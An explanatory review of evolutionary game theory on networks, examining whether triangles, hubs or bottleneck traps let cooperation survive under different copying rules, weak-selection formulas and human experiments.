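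Burgio and colleagues used two kinds of network, each with 500 players. The first was the Holme-Kim network with as many triangles as possible, which had an average degree of about 6 and an average clustering coefficient of 0.41. The second, by Sergey Dorogovtsev and José Mendes, had an average degree of about 4 and an average clustering coefficient of 0.73. It grows by linking each newcomer to both ends of a randomly chosen existing link, so every newcomer completes a triangle. Half the players cooperated at the start, everyone used the Fermi rule, and each run lasted up to 20,000 rounds.

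In a well-mixed population, cooperation in pairs requires a multiplier above 2. With β = 1, cooperation began to survive at multipliers of about 1.56 on the Holme-Kim networks (T = 1.39) and 1.50 on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks (T = 1.50). On random graphs with few triangles and no large hubs, it survived only when the multiplier was close to 2.

Burgio and colleagues then replaced some or all of the triangles with groups of three who played a single game together. When everyone played in threes, cooperation began at 60% of the well-mixed threshold on the Holme-Kim networks and 58% on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks, compared with 78% and 75% for pairs. The researchers conclude that playing in larger groups strengthens network reciprocity. But larger groups make cooperation easier only relative to a well-mixed population, where the threshold itself rises from 2 to 3. On the Dorogovtsev-Mendes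 networks, the multiplier that cooperators needed rose from 1.50 to about 1.74.

### How much hubs and triangles contribute

A short calculation shows how a hub makes cooperation possible in the pair game. Suppose half of everyone's neighbours cooperate. A cooperating hub with k neighbours earns k(1 + S)/2, which equals k(2 − T)/2. If its neighbours have u times as many neighbours as it does, a typical defector among them earns ukT/2. The hub earns more if

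T < 2 / (1 + u).

When everyone has the same degree, u is 1 and no prisoner's dilemma meets the condition. If the hub has three times as many neighbours as those around it, u is 1/3 and the limit is T = 1.5. Burgio and colleagues made a similar calculation for the best-connected 1% to 3% of players. It predicted that cooperation would begin at a multiplier between about 1.4 and 1.6 on both kinds of network, as in the simulations. The prediction was less accurate when the starting share of cooperators was far from one half.

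To test the effect of triangles, the researchers rewired the networks so that the average clustering coefficient fell to about 0.1. After rewiring, cooperation began at a multiplier of 1.60 instead of 1.56 on the Holme-Kim networks, and at 1.58 instead of 1.50 on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks. They concluded that unequal degrees account for the survival of cooperation and that triangles contribute little.

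The differences look larger when expressed as temptation. On the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks, rewiring lowered the highest T at which cooperators survived from 1.50 to 1.36, a loss of over a quarter of the range above 1. Hubs still explain most of the effect, but part of it comes from something the rewiring destroyed, either the triangles or a larger structure.

This is compatible with the large effect of triangles that Assenza and colleagues found on Holme-Kim networks. They set S to 0 and measured how many players cooperated. Burgio and colleagues used a negative S and noisy copying, and measured where cooperation began. Triangles can greatly increase the number of cooperators without much changing the temptation at which the last ones disappear.

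### Traps that are not bottlenecks

In Burgio and colleagues' simulations with β = 1, near the multipliers where cooperation began, up to 40% of runs on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks and up to 12% on the Holme-Kim networks still had both strategies after 20,000 rounds. Runs that settled on one strategy took fewer than 3,000 rounds on average. Extending the limit to 50,000 rounds made no significant difference, so the unfinished runs weren't just slow. With β = 0.1, the figures fell to 0% and 2%, which suggests that a trap lasts long only if payoffs have enough influence on whom players copy.

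These traps can't be bottlenecks on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks, because every link belongs to a triangle, which provides a detour, and there are no dead ends. Burgio and colleagues distinguish bottleneck traps, which low clustering and uneven degrees favour, from traps in which several players' payoffs depend on one another, so that no single link determines whether a strategy can pass.

The arrangement of Nora, Pia, Quinn and Otto shows how strategies can stall without a bottleneck. It can easily arise on a Dorogovtsev-Mendes network. Nora, Pia and Quinn form a triangle, and Otto joins by linking to both ends of the link between Pia and Quinn. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, Pia and Quinn earn 1.5 each by cooperating, and Otto earns 3 by defecting. If Otto copies one of them by mistake, he loses 0.5 to each of his defecting followers and is likely to switch back soon.

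But this example doesn't explain why such traps would need triangles, since Otto would keep defecting even without the link between Pia and Quinn. Triangles may matter because noisy copying gradually breaks up groups, and followers linked to one another can keep their side of a trap intact for longer, as in Assenza and colleagues' explanation. Burgio and colleagues looked for evidence by rewiring the networks.

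### Opposite results from rewiring

On the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks, traps remained frequent after the rewiring that kept each player's degree and clustering coefficient. No traps remained after the other rewiring, which kept the degrees of three-player chains but didn't preserve the triangles. The Holme-Kim networks gave the same contrast. Roca and colleagues had found the reverse on the key-signing network, PGP, where mixtures survived when the rewiring kept triples but disappeared when it kept only pairs and the number of triangles.

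| | PGP | Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 10,680 | 500 |
| Average degree | 4.55 | about 4 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Dead ends | Many | None |
| Game used to test the rewirings | Stag Hunt | Public goods game in pairs and threes |
| Copying rules in the study | Unconditional imitation and the replicator rule | Fermi rule |

The two studies probably examined different kinds of trap. PGP has the thinly connected regions in which bottleneck traps form, while the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks can't contain such traps. A trap among densely linked players may require a feature that is irrelevant to a bottleneck trap.

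The rewirings also differed more than one would expect from their names. In the 2020 version, two players of equal degree exchange one neighbour each, provided that those neighbours also have equal degrees. Every player still has neighbours of the same degrees as before, so the number of chains with any given combination of degrees stays the same. But the exchange can break triangles, and it evidently broke most of them, because the clustering coefficient fell to about 0.1. The method used for PGP would have prevented this, because it counts triangles separately from open chains and preserves both. Traps therefore persisted on PGP when the rewiring kept the triangles, but disappeared in the 2020 version, which broke most of the triangles.

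The remaining difference between the two rewirings is where they left the triangles. The PGP rewiring kept the total number but moved triangles away from players with few neighbours, and it didn't preserve the mixtures. The 2020 rewiring kept each player's own clustering, which left the triangles roughly where they were, and the traps survived. This supports the suspicion that the location of triangles matters more than their number. But the 2020 rewiring may also have changed little else. A swap must replace any triangle it breaks, which is difficult when every link belongs to one, so the rewired networks may have stayed close to the originals. The traps disappeared under the other 2020 rewiring, which is stronger evidence that they depended on triangles, or on some larger structure that vanished with them.

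Clustering and traps are therefore not always rival explanations. Triangles can help a cooperating group grow, as they do on the Moore lattice, but they can also accompany or support the divisions that keep two strategies apart. The clustering coefficient alone isn't enough to predict which effect will prevail. The scale-free networks of Assenza and colleagues and of Li and colleagues were both highly clustered and had similar degree distributions, and both studies used the same game and copying rule. Yet at T = 2 almost everyone cooperated on one network, while cooperation on the other had fallen well below the level on a network with hardly any triangles.

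## Noisy copying, weak selection and human players

Both explanations assume that players usually copy neighbours who earn more and seldom copy neighbours who earn less. A block of cooperators can grow only if the defectors at its edge copy the higher-earning cooperators, and a bottleneck holds only if the defector beyond it doesn't copy the low-earning new cooperator next to it. Copying mistakes weaken both effects, but not equally.

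### Mistakes at a bottleneck

The branch on which cooperation spread from Fay to Gus but not to Hal shows what mistakes do to a trap. With T = 1.4 and S = −0.4, Hal earns 0.8 more than a cooperating Gus, so he never copies him under unconditional imitation or the replicator rule. Under the Fermi rule he sometimes does, and Fay sometimes copies Gus when Gus defects:

| β | Hal copies a cooperating Gus | Fay copies a defecting Gus |
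|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% of the times he looks at him | Practically never |
| 1 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 45% |

The border can hold for thousands of rounds at β = 10, but it hardly exists at β = 0.1, where both strategies spread across it almost as easily as if payoffs didn't matter.

This agrees with the simulations in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, where lasting mixtures nearly disappeared when β fell from 1 to 0.1. The runs that settled on one strategy also did so faster. Near the multipliers where settling took longest, the average time fell from about 2,660 rounds to 380 on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks and from 1,490 to 710 on the Holme-Kim networks. The speed alone is weak evidence about traps, because when payoffs matter little, chance leads a population of only 500 players to settle on one strategy fairly quickly.

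Noisy copying weakened cooperation much less than it weakened the traps. In the pair game, the highest temptation at which cooperators survived fell from 1.50 to 1.39 on the Dorogovtsev-Mendes networks and from 1.39 to 1.36 on the Holme-Kim networks. This is probably because the Fermi rule depends on the size of the payoff difference, which is large between hubs and their neighbours. At β = 0.1, a cooperating hub that earns 27 more than a neighbour copies that neighbour by mistake only about 6% of the time, while Hal copies Gus almost half the time.

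Burgio and colleagues conclude that only traps can produce a lasting mixture. That may be true of their small networks, but Vukov and colleagues found another kind of mixture on random regular graphs with up to four million players. The share of cooperators settled at a level that didn't depend on the starting share. If the borders had frozen, the final share would have partly depended on the starting share, so these mixtures probably persisted because each strategy kept invading the other.

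### When mistakes do the work of triangles

Vukov and colleagues also found that the value of triangles depends on how often players make mistakes. They used the Fermi rule with S = 0 on networks where everyone has four neighbours. On the network of randomly joined triangles, the highest temptation T that cooperators could survive fell steadily as mistakes became more common (lower β). On the random graph without triangles, cooperators died out at any T above 1 when mistakes were very rare. As mistakes became more common, the highest T they could survive rose to a maximum at a β of about 2.7 and then fell. Once β was below about 2.5, cooperators survived higher temptation on this graph than on any of the other three networks compared.

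A few copying mistakes help cooperators because they can give a convert the second cooperating neighbour it lacks. If a defector exploiting the convert copies it by mistake before the convert switches back, the convert earns 2 instead of 1, and the remaining defectors around it may have a reason to copy it. With too many mistakes, groups of cooperators break up as fast as they form.

Mistakes can also help cooperation spread past a bottleneck. The network of four-player groups joined by single links has a clustering coefficient of 1/2, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that it responds to noise much as the triangle-free grid does. Random fluctuations in the payoffs can also cause mistakes, and in simulations by Matjaž Perc that the review describes, these fluctuations raised cooperation when copying was nearly free of error.

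Loops longer than triangles also harmed cooperation at high noise. Cooperators survived higher temptation on the random graph than on the four-neighbour grid because the grid's loops let a defector exploit two branches of cooperators at once, as on the kagome lattice.

On the Moore lattice, where triangles are common, more noise simply weakens the effect of the network. A 2008 study by Roca and colleagues tested the Fermi rule on this lattice. At β = 10 the results resembled those of the replicator rule, but at β = 0.1, where copying is noisier, they were close to those of a well-mixed population. Roca and colleagues argue that a neighbourhood with high payoffs has to convert its surroundings to benefit from its success. When copying is almost random, the gain spreads through the population before the neighbourhood can benefit.

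A formula by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak, which the same study quotes, shows how little remains. For weak selection on a random regular graph of degree k, when players compare themselves with one random neighbour, the population behaves like a well-mixed one in which S rises and T falls by

(1 + S − T) / (k − 2).

In the Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, cooperators took over the Moore lattice from a 50% start under the replicator rule. With eight neighbours, the formula gives −0.05 for this game, which raises the share of cooperators needed at the start from 65% to 70%, so the network now slightly harms cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma the formula's value is always negative, so a random regular graph can't rescue cooperators under this rule.

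### Players who choose the best reply

Under best response, players copy nobody and choose whichever strategy pays more against their neighbours' last moves. For a player with k neighbours, c of whom cooperate, the gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

c(1 − T) + (k − c)S.

In a prisoner's dilemma this is negative for every c, so everyone defects at the first opportunity, and neither triangles nor bottlenecks can prevent it.

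In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested this rule in all four types of game on lattices, random graphs, small-world networks and two kinds of scale-free network. Each player revised its strategy in about one round in ten. When half the players cooperated at the start, the results on every network were practically the same as in a well-mixed population.

Other starting shares of cooperators made a difference in the Stag Hunt. When a third of the players cooperated at first, cooperation won in about twice as much of the Stag Hunt square on the lattices of degree 4 and 6 as in a well-mixed population. Both lattices gave the same result although only the degree-6 lattice has triangles, so triangles can't be the reason for the increase.

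Some runs on the Moore lattice got stuck in a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, no player on a straight front gains by switching. A defector there earns 3T = 0.6 and would earn 3 + 5S = 0 by cooperating, while a cooperator earns 5 + 3S = 3.2 and would earn 5T = 1 by defecting. A defector at a step in the front has four cooperating neighbours and gains by cooperating, which moves the step along, so a front advances as long as it has a step. Hardly any runs got stuck on larger lattices.

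The conclusion that the network hardly matters may not extend to networks with clear communities. Roca and colleagues didn't include the artificial social networks on which *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* found lasting mixtures under best response. So the explanation based on well-paid converts doesn't apply under best response, but a kind of trap can still occur in coordination games.

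### Weak selection when everyone has the same degree

Under another rule, death-birth updating, a network can favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma even if payoffs have little effect on which neighbour is copied. In each step a random player dies and a copy of one of its neighbours takes its place. In a social setting, the player instead adopts a neighbour's strategy. Each neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to 1 + δ × its average payoff, where δ is very small.

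In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) calculated exactly when this process favours cooperation on any network. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a benefit b, and a defector does neither. Dividing the payoffs by b − c gives the familiar form, with T = b/(b − c) and S = 1 − T. For example, b = 3c gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5.

The process starts with one cooperator in a random position among N players and ends when everyone has the same strategy. If payoffs had no effect, the cooperator's strategy would take over with probability 1/N, since every player would have the same chance on average. Selection favours cooperation if the payoffs raise this probability above 1/N.

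To calculate this, Allen and colleagues trace strategies backwards in time. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, so a player's line of ancestors is a random walk on the network. When the walks from two players meet, the players have a common ancestor. The coalescence time of two players is the expected number of steps until their walks meet, where each step moves one of the two walks, chosen at random. It also equals the expected time that the two players spend with different strategies when payoffs have no effect.

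Let tₙ be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds

t₂ / (t₃ − t₁),

as long as t₃ is larger than t₁. The reason for the three distances is that players who compete for the same vacancy are two steps apart. A cooperator's neighbours, who may help it, are one step away, and its competitor's neighbours are three steps away from the cooperator. Cooperation gains if the cooperator's own neighbours share its strategy for long enough, compared with its competitor's neighbours, to make up for the cost.

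On a connected graph where everyone has k neighbours, all three times can be derived by moving one end of an n-step walk by one more step. If the two ends were on different nodes, the expected time until they meet falls by one, because one step has passed. If they were on the same node, the expected time goes from zero to the average time that two walks need to meet again, minus one.

That average is N. Two independent walks on such a graph visit all N² pairs of positions equally often in the long run, and in N of these pairs both walks are on the same node. They therefore meet once in N steps on average. This gives

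tₙ₊₁ = tₙ − 1 + N × (the chance that an n-step walk ends where it began).

| Steps, n | Chance of being back at the start | tₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | N − 1 |
| 2 | 1/k | N − 2 |
| 3 | Depends on triangles | N − 3 + N/k |

A walk can't return in one step because nobody is their own neighbour. It returns in two steps with probability 1/k, because the neighbour it reaches has k links and one of them leads back. Subtracting t₁ from t₃ leaves N/k − 2, so the critical ratio is

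(N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

Allen and colleagues give the same formula. They state that the time to meet again is N at every node, but their identity establishes this only for the average. The average is enough for the formula because the chance of returning in two steps is the same at every node.

Triangles first affect a random walk's chance of returning to its starting point at the third step. That chance is 3/64 on the Moore lattice and close to 0 on a random regular graph of degree 8, but it affects only t₄, which isn't part of the condition for selection to favour cooperation. For 100 players with eight neighbours each, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore 98/10.5, or about 9.3, whatever the clustering coefficient. The ratio approaches 8, the number of neighbours, as the population grows. If the population is no more than twice the number of neighbours, selection can't favour cooperation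 at any ratio.

A ratio of 9.3 corresponds to a temptation of only 1.12. Allen and colleagues also give a condition for other games, under which cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors. For a large population of degree 8, it becomes

T − S < 9/7.

This covers about 4% of the prisoner's dilemma square. Under unconditional imitation, a straight front advances on the Moore lattice when T − S < 5/3, which covers 22% of the square. The difference between the Moore lattice and the random graph therefore depends on how players copy, and it disappears under death-birth updating with weak selection.

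The formula also shows that cooperators do worse when players treat all neighbours equally. Suppose each player has eight neighbours and interacts with one of them seven times as strongly as with each of the others, and that this preference is mutual. A random walk that steps to the favourite then has a one-half chance of stepping straight back, and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio in a large population falls from 8, its value under equal treatment, to 3.5.

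### One star and two

When players have different numbers of neighbours, the shape of the network does affect the critical ratio. A single star, with one hub and any number of leaves, never favours cooperation. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. They all receive the same benefit from the hub, so a leaf that cooperates bears the cost and gains no advantage over the others. When a leaf dies, only the hub can replace it. In the formula, a walk with an odd number of steps always ends on the other kind of node, so t₃ equals t₁ and the denominator is zero.

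Linking the hubs of two such stars lowers the critical ratio to 5/2 if each hub has many leaves, or to about 2.7 if each has ten. The network is a tree, so it has no triangles or longer loops.

Suppose one star cooperates and the other defects. The cooperating hub earns nearly b − c on average, while the leaves of the defecting star earn nothing. If the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub has an advantage over those leaves. If the cooperating hub dies, the defecting hub earns almost nothing and competes with leaves who earn b − c. Cooperation therefore spreads across the link between the hubs more easily than defection, for much the same reason that Nora could convert Otto after he had turned his followers into defectors.

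Adding triangles to a single star also helps, but less. Linking the leaves in pairs, so that each pair forms a triangle with the hub, lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 8. Joining the hubs of many triangle-free stars to one another lowers it to 3/2, although the hubs then form triangles.

Uneven degrees usually make cooperation harder, however. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* that, under this kind of copying, networks with equal degrees have lower critical ratios than uneven ones with the same average degree. Santos and Pacheco found the opposite on scale-free networks. Part of the reason is probably that Allen and colleagues average each player's payoff over its neighbours, so a hub no longer earns more just by having many neighbours.

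### Taking over and staying mixed

Suppose 100 players are divided into ten groups of ten, with everyone linked within a group and very weak links between groups. As the links between groups weaken, the critical ratio approaches that of a random regular graph of 100 players with nine neighbours each, about 10.8. Bottlenecks might therefore seem to matter as little as triangles under weak selection.

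But the two populations behave very differently before one strategy takes over. With weak enough links, the divided population spends nearly all its time with some groups cooperating and others defecting. The critical ratio doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on how likely each final outcome is, not on how long the population takes to reach it. A condition on fixation, when everyone has the same strategy, therefore can't refute a result about lasting mixtures.

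Stronger selection can make a population take so long to settle on one strategy that the final outcome hardly matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this in their 2026 review with death-birth updating on a lattice of 10,000 players, with T = 1.7 and S = 0. The population soon settled on one strategy at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 it remained mixed and its pattern kept changing.

Allen and colleagues also use a different starting point, a single cooperator, while most simulations of triangles and traps begin with half the players cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma under unconditional imitation, a lone cooperator switches to defection in the first round on any network, so a test that starts with one would miss both mechanisms.

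The critical ratio is an incomplete measure of how well a network supports cooperation, because it gives the point at which payoffs start to help cooperators but not how much they help. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by comparing two uneven networks of 50 players. Still, the result for regular graphs is exact, and it rules out the idea that triangles help cooperation under every copying rule. Simulations by Allen and colleagues on several uneven networks suggest that their general formula stays accurate for costs of up to about 2.5% of a player's reproductive rate.

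### People on a lattice and around hubs

Whether either mechanism works among people depends on how they choose. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues had 1,229 people play the game on two networks, in what they describe as the largest such experiment up to then. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* reports that the players were final-year pupils from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. One network was a 25 by 25 grid where each of 625 players had four neighbours, and the other was scale-free, with hubs.

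The hubs made no difference to cooperation, which fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues note that the level was similar in smaller networks and in groups without a network. Players were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and if they had done so themselves. The researchers infer that players responded to their neighbours' actions and not to their neighbours' payoffs.

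A simplified version of this behaviour shows why the network might not matter. Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.2 plus 0.4 times the fraction of their neighbours who cooperated in the last round. If everyone cooperates with probability one third, the rule gives 0.2 + 0.4/3, which is again one third. This balance is the same on every network because the rule doesn't depend on how many neighbours a player has or how they are linked. On the grid, a population that starts at 60% cooperation would fall to 44% in the next round, then to 38% and 35%.

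Real players also took their own last move into account, and some cooperated or defected regardless of their neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled this mixture of behaviours and again found the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

This is strong evidence against the idea that hubs help because people copy whoever earns most. It doesn't test the effect of triangles, because a grid where each player has four neighbours contains none. The star of nine cooperators would also probably not survive among such players, because a person at a leaf would mainly notice that seven of their eight neighbours had defected.

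Hubs may still matter, depending on who occupies them. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* describes a more recent experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The researchers first identified responders who cared strongly about fairness. When these people had many neighbours, proposers around them made fairer offers. This result resembles Kleineberg's simulations, where cooperation on uneven networks lasted when the first cooperators were mostly hubs, but it concerns fairness in a different game.

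### People in tight groups

Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts tested clustering more directly in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011). Groups of 24 people played a public goods game on one of five networks, ranging from separate cliques, where all of a player's neighbours were linked to one another, to a random regular graph. The network had no significant effect on average contributions.

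The same seems to hold in the Stag Hunt, where simulations provide the strongest evidence that triangles help. Alberto Antonioni and colleagues reported in 2013 that people were no more likely to reach the better outcome on a highly clustered network than on a random one. Clustering had helped in simulations based on copying or best response, but simulations using the rule that the players actually followed matched the experiment.

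Neither result supports the idea that triangles help people to cooperate, but both are less informative about bottlenecks. If people respond to the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate, a tight group with few outside contacts could keep cooperating while another group keeps defecting. The average contribution in this divided population could still be the same as on a random graph. To detect a trap, an experiment would have to track the differences between groups over time and then add links between the groups.

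### Fixed partners can help

Keeping the same neighbours doesn't always help people cooperate either. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people who played on small square lattices. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in 10 they changed after each interaction. People changed their strategies in consistent ways, but these patterns did not promote cooperation.

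In 2014, David Rand and colleagues found that fixed networks can clearly help cooperation, using games with different benefits, costs and numbers of neighbours. Cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio was larger than the number of neighbours. It declined when the ratio was lower, or when the experimenters reshuffled the players between rounds. The weak-selection formula gives the same condition on the ratio for a large population, and this condition may explain why some earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed networks.

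The agreement doesn't show that people follow death-birth updating. The players met the same neighbours repeatedly and could cooperate in the hope of keeping them cooperative, a motive the models exclude. The comparison with reshuffled players shows that stable links mattered, but not whether triangles did, because the researchers varied the number of neighbours and the payoffs instead of comparing clustered and unclustered networks of the same degree.
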